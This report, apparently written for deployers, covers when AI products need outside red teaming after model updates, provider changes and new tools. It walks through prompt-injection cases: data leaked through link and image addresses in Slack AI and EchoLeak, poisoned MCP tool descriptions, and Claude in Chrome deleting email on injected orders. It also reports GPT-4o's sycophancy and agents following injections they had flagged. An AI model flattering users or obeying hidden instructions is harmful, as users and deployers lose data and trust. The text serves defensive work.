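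Clinicians could have tested for this by playing vulnerable users and returning to the same conversation over several days. OpenAI already had some evidence that outside testers could reveal emotional effects. Red teamers who tried ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2024 had started thanking it more often, and said "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI then researched ChatGPT's emotional effects with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including in a month-long study of 981 people. The voice that the testers had used made no difference, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

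OpenAI's own staff had given it a strong enough reason to delay HH. With GG, it might have needed outsiders to show a problem serious enough to justify losing the other improvements. It is therefore reasonable to commission an outside test after a rollback, especially if the fault may predate the version that drew complaints.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. These promises addressed the overruled warning, but they did not include outside red teaming for routine updates.

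OpenAI did broaden its testing. In October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the new version with the August one on new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added both subjects to its standard pre-deployment checks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a further step in which simulated users held long conversations with the model about subjects such as self-harm, adapting to its answers. OpenAI checked every response instead of only the last. The model scored broadly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. It scored slightly worse on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during its trials with real users.

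These tests still count violations of OpenAI's policies. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the related GPT-5.5 model's mental-health measures for doing the same. A model could praise every bad idea a user proposed and still score well, as long as the praise broke no rule.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about announcements. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed faults in a new version of ChatGPT's voice, including occasional sounds resembling advertisements or gibberish. Its short notes on tone changes in January, February and March 2026 described only improvements.

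Some updates now get their own system cards even when the model's name stays the same. In August 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to give more focused answers and to correct users when agreeing would not help them, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The older version continued to run in two other products, Work and Codex, so the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls them the July and August versions. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists additions for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

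### How much notice customers get

OpenAI gives much more warning when it removes a model than when it changes one. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) reports that Enterprise customers could try GPT-5.1 for seven days before it became their default. The other examples below come from OpenAI's release notes and announcements.

| Change in ChatGPT | Notice |
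|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 becomes the default, November 2025 | Seven-day trial for Enterprise and education customers; paid subscribers keep GPT-5 for three months |
| Removal of GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days |
| Removal of o3, August 2026 | 90 days |
| New behaviour for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name, August 2026 | Announced the same day |
| Accidental cut in GPT-5.2's extended thinking time, January 2026 | Explained 25 days later, with the correction |

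Deployers usually reach the models through an API, which lets their software send requests directly, and in April 2025 they could not easily tell whether they had received the flattering version. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was not yet available through the API. But The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* noted that one API option, chatgpt-4o-latest, still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model.

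A similar option is now called chat-latest. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company replaced the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, and recommends other models for finished products. Choosing one of those reduces the problem but does not remove it. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they handled images and advised customers whose products used images to rerun their evaluations. A deployer can follow that advice only if somebody reads the changelog and has evaluations ready to run.

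### Measuring the change in behaviour

An update's version number and stated purpose are poor guides to how much it changes a model's behaviour. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve response length, but OpenAI's automated monitoring found more content that needed flagging. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 Instant as giving clearer and more personal answers, but on deliberately difficult prompts about gore, the share of acceptable responses fell to 70.3%, from 86.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI found this drop by running the same test on both models.

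A provider could therefore compare the old and new versions on the same prompts and some long conversations, and have outsiders examine the change before release if the difference exceeds a set threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice has a test for material changes, but a provider also needs a rule for smaller updates.

Even a good comparison covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to measure, and in April 2025 nobody was measuring sycophancy. The testers' unease should have been enough to trigger an outside test, particularly because it conflicted with the metrics. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a short outside test whenever experienced staff objected would have caused little disruption. An unexplained jump in user approval might also justify a closer look, since the faulty training had rewarded approval.

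A deployer can apply a simpler version of this rule. The hotel chain could expand its regression test with conversations in which guests wrongly insist they are owed a refund, and run the test every month as well as after announced changes. If the assistant starts giving in to guests it used to correct, the chain should suspend the assistant's power to issue refunds and have outsiders test it, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

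## Changing the model provider: Cursor and OpenAI in 2026

A deployer sometimes has to replace its model, perhaps with one from another company. In August 2026 this seemed about to happen to Cursor, a program that developers use to write software with AI agents. Cursor offers models from several providers alongside its own. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August, and Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

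On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November and would supply no new models before then. It did not trust the new owner to respect its terms, because companies run by Elon Musk had broken them before. It did not mention any security flaw in Cursor.

The cutoff never happened, so Cursor never had to replace OpenAI's models. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now carries the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also promises stronger protections around the use of those models and their outputs, but according to Clubic's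 *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI gave no details of them.

### What Cursor's customers could find out

For about three months, customers had to plan for a change that might not happen. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed their options. They could switch to Claude or another model already in Cursor, install OpenAI's coding agent as an extension, or connect to OpenAI with their own API key. The key would have worked for chat and ordinary agent tasks, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents or automations. A team using its own key would therefore have had OpenAI's models for some Cursor features and other models for the rest, a combination that perhaps nobody had tested.

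The loss would have been small for Cursor as a whole. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for around 5% of Cursor's model traffic.

Neither Cursor nor SpaceX appears to have published any security test of the planned change or of the arrangement that replaced it. On its *Security* page, Cursor promised at least one penetration test a year by an outside firm, with a summary for customers who asked, but did not mention testing after a change of model. Cursor may well have tested in private, but customers could not tell from the public record whether any outside tester had attacked its agents while they ran on a particular model. A conventional penetration test might leave the model out.

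The changes that took place probably needed testing more than the cutoff would have. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX rewrote the interface but kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, runs its tools and returns the results. SpaceX also moved its own terminal tool to that harness. The GPT-6 models, which OpenAI had apparently withheld, arrived two days later.

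If the cutoff had gone ahead, most affected users would have moved to models Cursor already ran. Instead they gained models new to the product, including the one that attacked open-source projects in AISI's simulation. A company that planned to test only if it lost a provider would have cancelled the test in December, just as its agents were becoming more capable.

### Model retirement

Few deployers will lose a model because of a takeover, but anyone who builds on a provider's hosted models will eventually see one retired. Notice periods vary. OpenAI gave 15 days for GPT-4o and 90 days for o3 in ChatGPT. Cursor had 76 days, the most its contract allowed. That is enough time for an outside test and some repairs if the deployer books the testers at once, but 15 days is too short for a full independent evaluation.

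A model's retirement is a convenient trigger for red teaming because the deployer knows the date in advance. Once the provider switches the old model off, nobody can run a new attack on it as a baseline to see whether the replacement does worse. The deployer should therefore run its attacks on the old model before then, and keep the full outputs as well as the scores so that a different judge can rescore them.

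The other is the ability to roll back. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, but a deployer whose old model has been retired cannot do the same. It can only repair the new system while people use it, move to a third model, or switch off the affected feature. This is a strong reason to test before the retirement date, even though a later test would examine the same configuration.

### What changes when the product looks the same

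Suppose the hotel chain's provider retires the model behind the assistant, and the chain moves to another company's model. The chat window, instructions and tools stay the same, but the assistant's behaviour may change in ways that guests and managers don't notice at first.

| What the swap can alter | What could happen at the hotel |
|---|---|
| Refusals | The old model would not say whether a named person was staying there, but the new one confirms it |
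| Priority among instructions | The new model gives more weight to a command hidden in a guest's review |
| Tool use | The old model asked before it cancelled a booking, but the new one cancels first and reports afterwards |
| The provider's filters | The old provider blocked some attacks before they reached the model, but the new one leaves this to the chain |
| Logging and data terms | The new provider keeps conversations for a month, including passport numbers that guests have typed |

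Red teaming can reveal the first four of these changes, but finding the last requires reading the contract. Cursor's Privacy Mode, for instance, relies partly on agreements that its model providers will not store customers' code. Requests made with a customer's own API key would have gone to OpenAI outside those agreements, so a customer who depended on them would have needed to check whether its own OpenAI account offered the same protection.

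Instructions often fail on a new model because developers fitted the wording to the old one. A developer notices that the assistant reveals too much, adds a sentence forbidding it, and keeps rewording the sentence until the problem stops. Another model may apply the same sentence more narrowly, or stop following it when a later message contradicts it.

Filters can be just as specific to one provider. Some attackers imitate the markers that a provider uses to separate its own instructions from the user's text, or the format in which a model writes its private reasoning. A filter that removes one provider's markers may let another's through.

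A deployer that changes models may also need to adjust the strength of its defences. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) explains that strict limits on what an agent may do add little security when the model already resists most attacks, but make the agent much less useful. A weaker model may need those limits. A deployer with a robust model might therefore reasonably choose light restrictions, then become exposed when it moves to a cheaper, weaker model without tightening them.

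Some defences do seem to keep working when the model changes. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a protective layer that checks an agent's proposed actions, which its developers tested with several models. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded less than 4% of the time with every model. The agent's usefulness varied more. Under attack, it completed 77% of its tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 64% with GLM-4.7. The developers were testing their own defence, and an attacker who had studied it might do better. But the result suggests that a deployer can rely less on the model's own resistance to attack.

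The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work along similar lines. Model developers defend against prompt injection, while deployers isolate the agent, give it as few permissions as possible and monitor what it does. The deployer's measures work much the same with any model, provided the deployer enforces them firmly. Cursor asks for approval before an agent runs a terminal command, but customers can relax this requirement, and Cursor calls the looser settings "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

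### How much difference the model makes

The largest body of evidence comes from a public competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes how almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight providers. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, and AISI and several of the providers sponsored it. Across 44 scenarios, the agents had rules to follow and simulated tools to use. An agent acting as a medical clerk, for example, was allowed to open only the current user's records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and they shared $171,800 in prizes.

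Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 got a model to break a rule. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A deployer that tests a new model only by chatting with it would miss the attacks hidden in outside material, which succeeded more often.

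The competition is an imperfect comparison of models, because participants grew more skilled as it went on. OpenAI's o3, for example, was added late, which may have made it look weaker than it was. The researchers therefore selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One attempt was enough to make a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attempts, most models had failed in nearly all of them. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not in the competition, so the attacks that worked on them had been developed against other models.

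Robustness was largely unrelated to general ability. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini performed similarly on ordinary tasks but differed substantially under attack. A deployer therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable replacement will be safer.

Success rates were lower in a later competition but varied widely by model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to attack 13 models using instructions hidden in outside content. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, but a deployer that had switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro could have made these attacks about 17 times as likely to succeed without changing anything else.

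Two other experiments from 2026 come closer to a deployer's situation because they kept the harness fixed and changed only the model. *Trojan Horse* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories that contained hidden attacks. It found that changing the model moved the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, and concluded that security depends mainly on the model and secondarily on the harness. *ClawSafety* (2026) found a smaller gap in the same direction. In OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents, attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next safest model. Moving Sonnet to a different harness raised the attack success rate to 48.6%.

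Choosing the model with the best published score is unreliable, because the ranking of models can change with the product around them. *INFUSE* (2026) replayed successful attacks on the same models in a second coding harness and found that the models most vulnerable in the first were not always the most vulnerable in the second.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) moved the same malicious text from a tool's output to the description that tells a model what the tool does. The two models' order reversed in 44.9% of pairs. About half would have reversed if the rankings had been unrelated, so the ranking for tool outputs was of very little use in predicting the ranking for tool descriptions. Defences that worked on tool outputs also left substantial gaps in tool descriptions.

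A deployer can therefore use a provider's published figure to avoid a very weak model, but not to decide between two models with similar scores or to find which route into its own product needs attention.

### Whether old attacks still work on a new model

A deployer that changes models usually has attacks from earlier tests and can rerun them with little effort. How much it learns depends on whether the attacks transfer, meaning that those developed against one model also work on another.

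Attacks that work on one model often work on others, and those that beat more robust models tend to transfer more often. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested attacks that had worked on each of several models against the others. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, the most robust model in the study, worked on the others 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had beaten the weaker DeepSeek-R1. Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern, and also found that models from the same provider tended to share weaknesses.

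A regression test is therefore most useful when the deployer moves from a strong model to a weaker one. Any attack that got past the old model will probably get past the new one, so the test should expose the problem quickly. When the deployer moves from a weak model to a stronger one, the results can make the new model look safer than it is. Suppose the hotel chain has 40 attacks that beat its old model, and its new model resists 35 of them. The new model may be safer, but the chain has tested it only with attacks designed for the old one, and real attackers will design theirs for the new one.

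In its coding experiments, *Trojan Horse* replayed attacks that had worked on one agent against another. Attacks that stole data worked 59% of the time and attacks that inserted a backdoor worked 36% of the time, but attacking the second agent directly worked far more often. A deployer that changes providers should therefore have somebody attack the new model afresh, even if only for a day, before it trusts a good regression result.

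### Fine-tuning and undisclosed substitution

After a forced change, a deployer may want the new model to write like the old one. It might fine-tune the new model, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples, such as several thousand past conversations with guests. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards, and the provider's test results then no longer describe the model the deployer runs.

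In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the refusal training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no harmful content also weakened the refusal training, but less.

Betley, Tan and colleagues found a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Both studies used older models, and neither shows how much harm fine-tuning on a hotel's polite conversations would do to a current one. They do show that testing a model only on the subject of its training data may miss the damage. Fine-tuning should therefore prompt a new safety test even when the underlying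 model stays the same.

A model can also change without the deployer's knowledge. Many companies sell access to openly released models run on their own computers, and some alter a model to save money, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models with answers from the versions Meta released, and found detectable differences for 11 of the services.

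A detectable difference may be harmless. *INFUSE* found that attack success was about 2.5 percentage points higher when requests to the same model went through a different service, a difference that could have been due to chance. A deployer can watch for substitution with little effort by asking the same set of questions several times each week and comparing the answers with a saved sample. If the answers change without explanation, the deployer should ask the provider what changed and run its regression test. If the attack results have changed too, hiring outside testers becomes worthwhile.

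### Choosing a test for the replacement

The cheapest option is to rely on what the new provider has published, which sometimes includes serious outside testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes Gray Swan's recurring public competitions and says that Beam is taking part in a three-week bounty for prompt injections against finished agent products. Such results are useful for drawing up a shortlist, especially when the same people have attacked several candidates under the same rules. But they don't show whether a guest could talk the new model into an undeserved refund, because no one in the competition attacked the hotel chain's refund tool.

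A regression test at least covers the deployer's own product. Outside testers can look for new weaknesses in it, but they cost much more.

The choice depends mostly on whether strangers can put text in front of the model, through reviews, emails, web pages or shared code, and on what the system can do before a person checks it. An assistant that answers employees' questions about the staff handbook raises neither concern, so published results and a regression test should be enough. If the hotel assistant reads reviews and issues refunds, it raises both, and the chain should commission external red teaming before guests use the new model, unless an employee approves every refund or the software limits refunds to trivial amounts.

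If firm limits outside the model prevent the worst outcomes, the deployer can mostly just check that those limits still work after the swap. But if the product's main protection was the old model's safe behavior, the deployer needs a new outside test, because the swap removed what the last one examined.

A product like Cursor meets both conditions for an outside test, because its agents read code written by strangers and can run commands on a developer's computer. But it offers many models and adds new ones often, so fully testing each one would be impractical. The transfer results suggest that outside testers could instead develop their attacks against the most robust model, replay them on all the others, and spend their remaining time on any model that behaves unusually. They should also use the least robust model to test the limits set outside the model, because those limits have to stop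 more attacks when the model itself stops fewer.

Cursor's customers had 76 days to prepare, but another deployer might have only two weeks. A company that depends heavily on one provider can have outside testers include a second provider's model in its next scheduled test. It would still need to rerun the attacks before switching, because the second model or the product might have changed since, but it would not have to look for testers just before losing access to the old model.

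## Adding tools and data: Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude in Chrome

Connecting a product to a new tool or data source can make it much more dangerous, even if the model stays the same. The usual danger is prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can steal data when a product combines access to private data, exposure to content the attacker can write, and a way to send information out. Many useful products have one or two of these. This attack requires all three, so adding one harmless-looking tool can make a product vulnerable.

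Suppose the hotel assistant initially only looks up bookings for the front desk. It can read private data, but only staff write to it and only staff see its answers. The chain then lets it summarise guests' reviews, so strangers can write text that the model will read. An instruction hidden in a review could make the summary misleading, but it could not send data to anyone outside the chain. Finally, the chain adds a tool for emailing guests. An attacker could now write a review that instructs the assistant to look up next week's arrivals and email the list to an outside address. This is possible even though the model has not changed, and the email tool may have passed all its own tests.

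The route by which data leaves is sometimes hard to recognise. When a chat window displays a link or an image from the web, the address can contain text that the model wrote, and whoever runs the website can read it. An assistant that reads strangers' text and can cancel bookings could also do a lot of damage without sending any data out.

VentureBeat's account of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, suggests that a model's vulnerability to prompt injection can depend heavily on its tools. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two settings probably differed in more than their tools, but a deployer that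 had seen only the coding result would have had no warning of the risk in the graphical interface.

### Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In August 2024 PromptArmor, a firm that sells monitoring of AI products, found a way to make it leak secrets from private channels. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an attacker with an account in the workspace could post an instruction in a public channel that nobody else had joined. When another employee asked Slack AI for a software access key stored in a private channel, the assistant retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instruction. It replied with a link whose address contained the key, and clicking the link sent the key to the attacker. The reply cited only the employee's own channel, so the employee could not easily tell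 where the link came from.

On 14 August, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack began to include uploaded files and connected drives in the assistant's answers. Until then an attacker had needed an account in the workspace, but after the change a stranger might only have to get an employee to upload a PDF with hidden instructions. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change and did not try this route, so the wider exposure was a prediction, though a reasonable one because Slack AI had already followed instructions it found in messages.

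On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that every member of a workspace can search its public channels by design. PromptArmor then published its findings, and Slack announced a patch the next day, according to SC Media, a security news site. Slack was right about public channels, but its reply did not address the private key leaked through the link. Because each feature in the attack worked roughly as Slack had designed it, a review that examined search, files and links separately could have approved them all.

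Slack had good reason to commission a test before it turned on the file feature, and the test could have been small. Testers would have needed to check whether text in an uploaded file could change the assistant's answers, and whether an answer could leak private data. They would also have had an agreed contact at Slack who understood what they were looking for. PromptArmor had no such arrangement and spent five days answering questions before Slack rejected its report. Administrators at Slack's customers could simply keep the assistant from reading files until someone had tested it.

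### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's email, documents and chats to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal some of this material by sending the employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with other material, and its answer would include an image whose address contained confidential data. The employee's software then requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the outsider.

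Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a filter for malicious instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on which websites Copilot's window could load images from. Aim got past all three and used one of Microsoft's own trusted services to pass the data on. A tester assigned to only one of these defences might have rated a gap in it as minor, assuming the others would hold.

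*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers. Customers mostly have to rely on Microsoft for this, because the attack could also keep Copilot from citing the malicious email. The paper also describes Shadowleak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. It sent stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, where a customer's own security monitoring might never detect it.

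The flaw took months to fix. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, said the whole process took five months, partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the final fix to May, which would make it about four months.

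If Microsoft had commissioned a test a week before connecting Copilot to email, and the testers had found EchoLeak, the company would have had to choose between a long delay and a launch with a known critical flaw. A company planning such a connection should therefore book the test months ahead, or build the product so that it can launch without the risky source. An option to keep outside communications away from Copilot would have been useful from the start. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches added options to do this in some settings.

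The testers would also have needed time. Aim's researchers, who were uninvited, spent about three months working out how Copilot was built. Microsoft could have shortened this by explaining its filters to outside testers, as OpenAI did for AISI. The testers would have known what to look for, because similar attacks had already worked in "a dozen different products", as Willison wrote when Aim published its findings.

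Only Microsoft could fix the flaw, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. An outside test commissioned by a customer might still have found the flaw, but in practice it would have been useful for deciding whether to turn on Copilot for people with access to sensitive files.

### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic itself found the main problem with its browser extension before any customer used it. Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, reads pages, clicks and types in a browser where the user is already logged in to other services. It therefore had all three parts of Willison's combination from the start.

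Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one successful attack, Claude followed instructions in an email posing as a security notice and deleted the user's messages without asking. When Claude acted without step-by-step approval, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic also thought the product was not ready for general release, and limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers. It blocked financial sites and some other risky categories, and had Claude ask before making purchases or sharing personal data.

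Claude in Chrome became available to all subscribers to Anthropic's most expensive individual plan in November 2025. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported its general release to paying users on 27 August 2026. Anthropic published new figures with each release.

| Published | Attacks and model | Success without the safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
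| August 2025 | Four browser-specific types of attack | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Harder set from professional red teamers, Opus 4.5 with safeguards of November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | The same harder set, Opus 5 with current safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 show how quickly a test can go out of date. In November 2025, the model with its best safeguards let through 1.4% of attacks, which Anthropic said still represented "meaningful risk". According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the same model and safeguards let through 16.7% of the harder set. For the later test, Anthropic also turned on extended reasoning and changed its scoring, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But better attacks probably account for most of the difference,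 and a deployer still relying on the November result would have been far too confident.

Anthropic retired its original test set because none of the attacks in it still worked on its newest models. With the full safeguards on, attacks from the harder set succeeded against only one recent model, Claude Fable 5, 0.3% of the time, and Anthropic judged all of those successes to be low severity. These very good results may slightly overstate the product's security, because Anthropic trains its models and safeguards on attacks that have worked before, some of them from outside red teamers, and an attacker with new ideas might do better. In a separate prompt injection test by Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

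Meanwhile, security firms kept finding flaws in the extension's ordinary software, which none of these percentages measure. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack your online browsing* describes one that Koi Security found. The extension trusted every site under Anthropic's claude.ai address, and a flaw in one of those sites could let a malicious page take control of a user's browser as soon as the user visited it. Anthropic patched the flaw. In April 2026 another firm, LayerX, reported that other browser extensions could send commands to Claude. Anthropic replied that it had already found the problem internally, according to Shrivastava in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*.

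Anthropic responded to LayerX by restricting such commands to a few preset tasks, but some of those tasks read the user's email, documents and calendar. In July, Manifold Security showed that a malicious extension could still start them by faking a click. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) confirmed that the weakness remained in the current version and reported no patch as of 14 July. By default, the user had to approve the task, but if they had turned approval off, it ran silently. Manifold raised the flaw's severity score from 7.7 to 9.6 for that case.

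Six weeks later, Anthropic made automatic approval the default. A classifier now checks each action against what the user asked for and blocks any that don't match. This should help against instructions hidden in a web page, but it might help less against a faked click, which makes the attacker's task look like the user's own request. Anthropic's announcement gives results only for prompt injection. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported new research on malicious extensions that could manipulate the agents in several browsers, including Claude in Chrome.

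Anthropic set a good example for other companies by testing before the pilot, publishing a poor result and keeping the pilot small. Its tests mostly covered how the model responded to hostile text, while the security firms attacked the software around the model. An organisation that commissions a test of a new browser tool should ask for both. It should also ask for a new test before it removes an approval step, even if it adds no tool, because earlier testers may have rated a flaw as minor on the assumption that a person would have to click "allow".

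### Tools that other companies run

Slack, Microsoft and Anthropic each controlled most of the software in these cases, but many agents now use tools run by someone else, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a description of each of its tools, which the agent's software passes to the model. A malicious operator, or someone who has broken into the server, can put a prompt injection in a description, and the model may follow the injection without ever using the tool.

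In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested this with 18 models and 12 ways of connecting them to tools, 11 of which were frameworks (software kits for building agents). Each agent had access to a file containing a planted secret, a legitimate server with tools for reading files and sending web requests, and a malicious server. The user made an innocent request. Across 45 attack scenarios, the agent took a step that the attacker wanted in 22.9% of valid tests.

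The true risk of theft in these scenarios is probably somewhere between that figure and about 2.8%, the share of valid tests (255 of 9,215) in which the researchers confirmed that the secret reached the attacker's address. In many of the other successes, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which in this experiment recorded the call but sent nothing on. A real attacker would have built a tool that did. Success rates ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% across models.

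None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions. Two did better than the rest by accident, one because it rejected tools with duplicate names and the other because it rarely completed the requests the attacks needed. The researchers built a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, so it would stop some crude attacks but could not replace a test.

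In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the prompt injection and then followed the attacker's instruction anyway. Testers should therefore judge an agent by its actions, even if its output identifies the attack.

Even if a deployer tests a tool server before approving it, the operator can change the server afterwards. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that passes its security review with harmless descriptions and then silently replaces them. According to the catalogue, current MCP software does not warn users when this happens. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes the weakness to the protocol, which gives a deployer no way to lock the version of a description it has approved. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often such changes occur. But a description that turns malicious after approval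 reaches the model by the same route as one that was malicious from the start, so the success rates they measured are probably a fair guide to both.

They recommend storing a digital fingerprint of each description at approval and comparing it every time the agent connects. This takes little work and gives the deployer a trigger it would otherwise lack. However, *MCP-38* also lists servers whose operators change the code behind a tool without changing its description, which the fingerprint would not reveal. A deployer can reduce much of this risk by running its own copy of the server's code. Otherwise, it should treat everything the server returns as untrusted text.

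Shaikh and Montaruli reported five flaws to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's own software kit said that the applications using it should review what tools do. LangChain, the most widely used of the frameworks, said validation did not belong in its library. Microsoft answered that its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible, since a framework's developers cannot know which servers a customer has vetted. Together, they leave the checking to the company that connects the server, which may never have looked at its code.

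### Which tool changes need an outside test

A tool change deserves an outside test if it opens a new path, regardless of how many tools are involved. A path is new if it lets new people put text in front of the model, or lets the model reach new data, send information in a new way or take new actions. Removing a requirement for human approval also opens a path. The table applies this to the hotel assistant, assuming that it already reads bookings and guests' reviews.

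| Change | New path? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The chain rewords its own description of the booking tool | No | Regression test |
| A new supplier provides room prices, as numbers only | No, if software rejects anything except numbers | Regression test, and check that the software does so |
| Guests can upload PDFs | Yes, for strangers' text | Outside test first |
| Replies can display images from any website | Yes, for data to leave | Outside test first, or allow only the chain's own images |
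| The assistant can read passport scans | Yes, to more sensitive data | Outside test first |
| Refunds no longer need an employee's approval | Yes, to unchecked action | Outside test first |
| A restaurant-booking server changes its tool description | Unknown | Disconnect it until someone has compared the versions |

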